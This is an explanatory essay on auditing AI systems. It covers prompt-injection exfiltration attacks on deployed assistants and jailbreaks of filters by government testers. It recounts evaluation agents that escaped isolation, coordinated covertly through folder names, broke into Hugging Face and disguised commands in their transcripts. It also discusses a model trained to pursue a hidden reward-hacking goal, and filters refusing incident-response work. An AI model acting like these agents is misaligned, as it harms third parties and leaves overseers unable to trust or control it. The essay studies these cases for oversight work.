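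*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described one reason AI systems can fail in new settings. Many models may fit a developer's data equally well, and training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Suppose nurses at one hospital order a certain blood test for every patient with a fever and no one else. Sepsis model A flags patients with a fever, and model B flags patients who had the blood test. The two models give identical answers for every patient there, so no evaluation on that hospital's data could tell them apart. At a second hospital, which gives the blood test to everyone on admission, model B flags every patient. If P and Q are the patient distributions at the first and second hospitals, Risk(A; P) equals Risk(B; P), but Risk(B; Q) can be far higher than Risk(A; Q).

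D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random numbers used at the start. The copies had nearly the same test scores but behaved differently under new conditions, for instance on eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. So if a developer retrains an approved model with the same code and data, the new copy may behave differently in use even if its test score is the same. An auditor would have to repeat the tests under new conditions as well as the original test.

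### Chatbots and the people who ask them

A chatbot's setting includes its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem to imagine having, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted.

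When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who consulted the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

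The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, down from 94.9%, often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave incomplete information. Many people also did not pick out the right condition from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct.

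The models were partly at fault. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring doesn't explain why they did worse than people using a search engine, whose answers were scored the same way.

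Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using the models scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

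The researchers collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and current models would probably do better on the scenarios alone. The people using them might not do better, since the models in the study could already answer most of the scenarios correctly without a user. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or might panic. An auditor of a medical chatbot would still have good reason to insist on a trial with people.

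### Attacks on products in use

Most of what is known about attacks on AI products comes from individual cases, because nobody has a complete record of them. Hospitals, by contrast, can count their errors because they follow up every patient.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes an indirect prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's e-mails and documents. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail with hidden instructions, and Copilot later reads it along with the company's own files. The instructions make Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's software automatically requests the image, which sends the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

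Copilot had several defences against this, and the attack got round each of them. The e-mail was worded in a way that a filter for injected instructions didn't detect. Copilot also removed links to outside addresses, but it missed links written in a less common format. It loaded images only from approved addresses, so the attack went through a Microsoft Teams address on the approved list. This is an adaptive attack in the sense used earlier. It demonstrates that such attacks can defeat the combined defences of a complete product, which a laboratory test of a single defence can't show.

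The security company Aim found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before the details became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that had used the flaw.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. It worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests, but those tests covered one finished attack against one version of the product and did not measure how hard such an attack is to find. ShadowLeak sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so an attack of this kind outside a test might have left no record in the victim's browser or the employer's security software, and the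 victim might never have known about it.

However, criminals and spies do use AI products to carry out attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the agent that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, so a filter that judged each request separately would have had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and closed the accounts. It did not name the victims, so outsiders have had to rely largely on its report.

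The phishing e-mails that Barracuda described in October 2026 show that attackers are also trying indirect injection on ordinary inboxes.

### A test that broke into another company

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could carry out cyber-attacks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks, to measure what the models could do without them.

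The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended each of them to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, which had internet access. Some agents found a flaw that let them reach the internet through it. They also found that they could leave each other messages in the names of folders there. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

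The tasks were part of the problem. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, which rewarded it.

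Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit these flags, because the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any flags obtained the wrong way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the flags they already had would have been accepted.

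Some of the agents' reasoning logs acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One said: "This is arguably unauthorized." The agent carried on.

The agents used login credentials left exposed online, then uploaded a malicious dataset that let them run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and call in outside specialists. By OpenAI's count, the agents also got into four accounts on four other online services.

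Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring flagged the activity, and it had shut the agents out by 13 July. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, still not knowing whose model was responsible. By the time OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in the next day. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

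Safeguards also hindered the response. Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. Red teams usually count refusals of ordinary requests, which would not have revealed this problem.

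OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack. METR thinks it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off would have blocked many of the agents' actions, though METR did not test this. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how agents behave when OpenAI's customers use them, and much better evidence about how OpenAI set up the test. OpenAI ran its most capable agents with the fewest safeguards because it treated the test as separate from the outside world, but that separation failed.

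### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed seven questions with METR in advance. This scope left out the events during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had already set out what a full investigation should examine, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

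The evidence improved because the investigators asked for more. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. METR then looked for the agents that had written a random sample of 100 messages, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

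There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading. It did catch ordinary mistakes, including one agent that described differences between two datasets that did not exist. The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 of them, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and more skilful ones would have been harder to find. (Whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is a separate problem for auditors.)

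METR also admits to a conflict of interest that any invited investigator would have. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate them. It says this worry affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

Even so, the investigation changed the account of what had happened. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence suggested the models were trying to get solutions to the test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that they had mostly been trying to work out how the scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had the flags.

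### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Suppose attackers make N attempts on a product and each succeeds with probability p. Let d be the chance that someone notices a success, and s the chance that whoever notices it makes it public. The expected number of public incidents is then

R = N × p × d × s

Two products can have the same number of reported incidents even if one is much easier to break into. In a hypothetical case, attackers make a million attempts on one product and one in 10,000 succeeds, while they make 10,000 attempts on another and one in 100 succeeds. Each product suffers 100 successful attacks, although an attempt on the second is 100 times as likely to succeed. If people notice a tenth of these attacks and publish half of those, each product has five incidents on record. A rise in reported incidents is also ambiguous, since it could come from more attacks, weaker products,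 better monitoring or more openness.

We have no figure for N in any of the cases above, and there are reasons to think that d is often small. ShadowLeak could have left no trace where victims would look. OpenAI found the four accounts on other services because it was already investigating a much larger break-in, and it found a few more from other tests in the same review. Hugging Face had automated monitoring and staff who could act on it, but a smaller company might have noticed nothing.

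Unlike incident records, experiments can measure how often attacks succeed. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition on indirect prompt injection recorded every attempt and found that 3.2% succeeded. But the volunteers knew more than most real attackers do, so multiplying that rate by the number of phishing e-mails in the world would not give the number of successful attacks. Incident records can't supply the real-world rate either, but they do show that an attack works on a product people use, and how it harms them. They can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as agents recruiting each other through a package store.

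A failure rate would be easier to calculate for the Hugging Face breach than for the others, because OpenAI knows how many agents it ran. METR says only that there were at least tens of thousands, because OpenAI withheld some details. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the message board. But that would be a poor estimate of how often a single agent goes wrong, because the agents were not independent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them joined in, most of them soon after one agent had posted a method that worked. Running the same agents one at a time, with no way to leave each other messages, would probably have given a much lower figure and missed how the attack spread.

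## Why outside auditors are proposed, and what they have found

METR's investigators could correct OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let them read the agents' transcripts. Advocates of third-party audits want that kind of access to become routine. Their argument has four steps:

1. The people who use an AI system, or live with its effects, can't test it properly themselves.
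2. The developer can test it, but gains from a good result.
3. Much of the relevant evidence is confidential, often for good reasons.
4. An independent party should therefore examine that evidence and report on it.

Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed version of this argument. Their co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three assessment organisations that OpenAI has since let in. These organisations stand to gain from more auditing, so each step of the argument deserves close scrutiny.

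### What outsiders can test without help

Some buyers can test a system well. The four US health systems that checked Epic's second sepsis model against a large set of their own patients' records learned which cut-off each of them needed. But a person who asks a chatbot about a headache has no comparable data. Customers can't easily measure resistance to attack either, since few could recruit as many attackers as Gray Swan did for its competitions.

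Specialists can do some of this testing without anyone's permission. METR lists 15 evaluations of AI models since 2023. It did three without the developer's involvement, all on models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. It did the other 12, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in partnership with those companies.

A tester with an ordinary account can attack a closed product too, but can't switch off its filters or stop the company from changing it halfway through the test. Such a tester also has no access to models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach were copies of an unreleased model, so no customer could have tested them beforehand. The first step of the argument is therefore stronger for what happens inside a company than for the behaviour of products on sale.

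### How a developer can mislead without lying

The second step doesn't require anyone to fake a result. Suppose half of all safeguards are sound. A sound one passes a particular red-team test 90% of the time, and a weak one passes 30% of the time. If a developer runs the test once and publishes the result either way, a pass means the safeguard has a 75% chance of being sound. Now suppose another developer can run the test up to three times and publishes only a pass. Almost every sound safeguard will eventually pass, but so will 66% of weak ones, and the chance that a safeguard with a published pass is sound drops to 60%. Every published result is true, and a reader can't tell the two developers apart, but an auditor who can read the test logs can.

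Developers also have reasons to look for their own weaknesses, since a public failure loses them money and customers. Some publish bad results too. Anthropic, for example, reported that four people got through all eight questions in its public demonstration. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't tell how much of a developer's account to believe. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether they softened or left out unfavourable findings.

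### Why not publish everything, pay for bugs or use internal auditors?

Developers could reduce secrecy without auditors by publishing more about their systems, but a full description of a filter and its known weak points would help attackers, and details of training would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and add that much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Developers would also still choose what to disclose.

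Bug bounties bring in outsiders who see only the product and attack it on questions the company has chosen. Participants in Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreak for one version of its filter, but experts working outside the bounty did. A bounty also cannot show how a company handles warnings. For example, prompting a chatbot would not have revealed that some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board when the leaders handling a related incident did not.

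Internal auditors can see all of this, know the systems well, and work on them all year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, says outside assessment complements this work and doesn't replace it. OpenAI likewise describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the ones it runs under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. This division of labour is reasonable, because three outsiders with six days could not have reconstructed the Hugging Face breach without the logs and searches that OpenAI's staff supplied.

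Outside review matters more when the reviewer disagrees with the developer. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. An internal reviewer could have raised the same objections, but readers would probably not have heard about them.

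The fourth step has a gap because, if the evidence stays confidential, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if the auditor is competent, has seen enough of the evidence, and can publish conclusions the developer dislikes.

### What government testers found in 2025

The US and UK governments already had this kind of access through voluntary agreements. In July 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on any other website where the user had logged in.

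CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an indirect prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A red team that tested only the language model would have missed the software flaws, and ordinary security testers might have dismissed them as harmless. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake, judging a whole system by examining one part, an abstraction error. CAISI had specialists in both fields, and early access had helped them understand how the product worked. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

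UK AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, some of which led to engineering fixes and further training of its filters.

In September 2025, the same month as OpenAI, Anthropic published its own account of working with the two institutes. Government testers had got past early versions of its filters by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic fixed that flaw. The testers had also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the filters didn't recognise them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response, because a patch for that one attack wouldn't have stopped similar ones.

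These accounts come from the developers, who chose what to include. They are still good evidence that outsiders find serious flaws that a company's own testers have missed. They don't indicate how many flaws remain, though a second team's results can be used to estimate that. If an internal team finds n₁ flaws and an independent team finds n₂, with m flaws on both lists, then the total is roughly

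N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The overlap between internal and external findings can be used to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. If the internal team finds 20 flaws and the outsiders find 10, with five on both lists, the internal team caught half of what the outsiders found, so it has probably caught about half of everything. That makes about 40 flaws, of which 25 are known and 15 are not. The method comes from counting wild animals and assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher. If developers published the overlap, readers would learn more from it than from a list of fixes.

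### One assessment of four companies

Most outside testing looks at one product, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, looked at how four companies use AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write before they answer. The companies also supplied confidential information on what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

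METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

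Events in July fit this assessment fairly well. OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board and broke into another company, and people shut them out within days. The breach was not fully a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, and one incident can't confirm such a hedged assessment. Still, a company that had read the report in May had reason to check what its agents could access.

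The companies had no right to approve the report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they decided which of their confidential information could appear in it. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A customer choosing between two developers would most like to see those comparisons. METR says that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this shaped the terms it offered them.

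### What deeper access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send queries to a model will miss too much. An auditor who has the model's weights can use gradients to search for attacks, study its internal workings, and train it further to reveal abilities hidden by its refusals. They also recommended access to information outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

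The linear image classifier from the section on attack experiments illustrates the first advantage. An attacker who knew its 3,072 weights could immediately work out the best change to an image. One who could only query it, and saw its exact score each time, would have to alter the image's numbers one at a time, which would take about 3,072 queries and still be practical. A large language model has vastly more weights and possible inputs, so a tester who can only query it can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that might matter.

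An experiment at Anthropic compared auditors with different access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden aim. During training, a program called a reward model scores the language model's answers, and its scoring has quirks. The researchers invented a list of quirks, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the language model to exploit them even when this made its answers worse for the user. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

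Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model with prompts, and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity.

The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. The data may also have made the task unusually easy, because the researchers had planted the aim partly through documents that described the quirks. Nobody would have written such documents about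 unwanted behavior that a model learned by accident.

### What deeper access risks

Giving outside auditors more access also increases the risk of leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that people embedded with them could carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees might hesitate to speak frankly while company staff are observing. And because there are few qualified assessors, limiting each to one company at a time would leave some developers without one and make studies of several companies harder.

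Assessors are also targets for thieves. In its *Updates*, METR reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A similar theft could be far more serious if an assessor kept a copy of a leading model's weights. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or use an interface that runs their analyses without handing over the weights.

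OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the boundaries of cyber evaluations at two external testing partners. Such tests sometimes run with lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do, as in the Hugging Face case. Each additional tester is another place where a less restricted model may run, so its isolation has to be at least as good as the developer's.

### The embedded agreements of autumn 2026

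In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". But the Indian Express cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

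Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives most of the terms of Anthropic's agreement. The best sources for the terms of Apollo's are UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

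| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | six | six |
| Duration | not stated | four months |
| Subject | the company's risks, incidents and safety practices | four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Systems | company laptops, office space and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | code, data, training records and model versions relevant to the agreed claims and periods |
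| Off limits | customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | only employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can propose others |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | two reports, but anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
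| Redaction | narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and explain how a redaction limits its conclusions. These protections are useful, but if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, OpenAI can still keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them.

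The other three agreements at OpenAI are harder to compare because less is public about their terms, such as how many people are involved and for how long. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in examining the inside of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour late in training.

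Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator METR's terms. It is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights with new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship. That makes some sense for a first project, but it gives a new evaluator that hopes to move up a tier a motive to be agreeable.

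Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that talking to staff helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

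Her objection has merit because an agreed list of claims covers only the problems its writers thought of. Checking four claims about subversion might not have led Apollo to a message board made of folder names. But auditors are more likely to answer a narrow question thoroughly in four months. It would be a problem if readers took four narrow answers as a judgment of the whole company.

The size of the audit team is a concern at Anthropic too. The company compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established method, and that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Krell's firm sells security services,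 but he has a point. Six people working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days. That is very little for auditing a whole company, even though it is nearly 30 times what the three investigators at OpenAI spent on the single question of the Hugging Face breach.

Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at AAL-1, the first of their four assurance levels. They recommend AAL-2 for the leading developers. This level requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of the company as a whole. Anthropic's terms look like a move towards AAL-2. OpenAI's terms give deep access to selected parts of the company, so even four excellent reports would leave much of it unexamined.

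### How much a redaction can remove

An earlier METR project shows why the redaction clause matters. Between 12 August and 29 October, under a separate arrangement, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's development was speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

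Outside judgment was useful here. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to speed up, which would have worsened the risks that worried METR. That is a plausible reason to withhold the details from the public,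 but not from a second assessor, who could have checked METR's reasoning in private.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages with that person to disappear.

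Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's statement of 9 October. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in a public letter. The leaders denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

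The researchers give a different account. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni denies leaking any of OpenAI's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to pull back from outside oversight.

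The company did not pull back entirely, since it signed METR as one of four assessors in November. Korbak takes those agreements to mean that Altman's promise of employee-like access was an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to abandon quietly.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it believes the researchers shared. If the researchers did leak designs, the companies' fear of leaks is justified; otherwise, employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for talking to an assessor, even when their work requires it. Either way, staff need written rules on what they may tell an assessor.

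Anthropic's list of forbidden categories comes close to such a rule, but it includes model architecture. The dismissed researchers say they had been warning OpenAI about architecture, because some new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An assessor who can't learn about a model's architecture may be unable to tell whether the model's written reasoning will remain a usable record of what it is doing.

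## Whether an audit can itself be manipulated

A company that knows what an auditor will check can clean up only that part. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report of this happening in Japan, where regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking every advertisement.

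Audits of AI models are open to the same tactic, because auditors usually send their questions to the developer's own servers. A company can also spoil a study without intending to cheat. During a 2020 study of Facebook and polarisation, for example, the company changed the algorithm under study without notice.

### What 100 correct answers prove

Suppose an auditor picks 100 dangerous requests at random from a large pool, and a developer's chatbot refuses them all. If the public uses the same chatbot, the auditor can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than about 3% of the requests in the pool. But the developer could save the 100 requests, switch to a cheaper and weaker chatbot, and add a block list of exactly those requests. An auditor who repeated the test would get 100 refusals again, but could safely conclude only that the system refuses those 100 requests.

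New requests would reveal more. If the weaker chatbot complies with 10% of the requests in the pool, 29 new ones have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure, provided the developer can't tell them from ordinary traffic.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its result would stay accurate after any such switch. Let h* be the tested model, S the audited queries, and H(h*, S) the set of models that the company could use and that agree with h* on every query in S. If μ(h) is the property being measured and μ̂ is the auditor's estimate, the audit is manipulation-proof to within ε when

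max over h in H(h*, S) of |μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

An ordinary audit only has to estimate μ(h*), the value of the property μ for the tested model h*, to within ε. Yan and Zhang study fairness, where μ is the difference between two groups' approval rates, but the definition works for any property that depends only on a model's answers, such as its refusal rate.

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and its model approves half of each group. The auditor checks the model's decisions for 50 men and 50 women. The lender then switches to a model that makes the same decisions for those 100 people but approves all the remaining men and rejects all the remaining women.

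| Approvals | 50 men checked | 50 women checked | 450 other men | 450 other women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 25 | 25 | 225 | 225 | 50% | 50% |
| Model used afterwards | 25 | 25 | 450 | 0 | 95% | 5% |

The auditor's estimate of no gap was exactly right for the tested model, but the model now in use has a gap of 90 percentage points. Checking more people only slowly reduces how far the company can move the gap. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the auditor checks half of one group and gets an accurate estimate, yet the company can still move the gap by up to 50 points.

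### Why flexible models are harder to audit

The lender could do this because its new model could give any combination of answers. A simpler model would have given the lender less freedom to do so. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above a certain income and nobody below it. Once the auditor finds two applicants with neighbouring incomes, one approved and one rejected, it can work out all the other answers.

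Yan and Zhang's best procedure uses this kind of knowledge, along with earlier answers, to choose each query. Finding the best next query takes too much computation to be practical, so they also give an approximate version. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues note in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that even this version requires the auditor to train many copies of the model, which is impractical for large models.

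They also proved that if a model can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the queries beats random sampling. The range of gaps that the company could still produce is

2 − (share of the first group checked + share of the second group checked)

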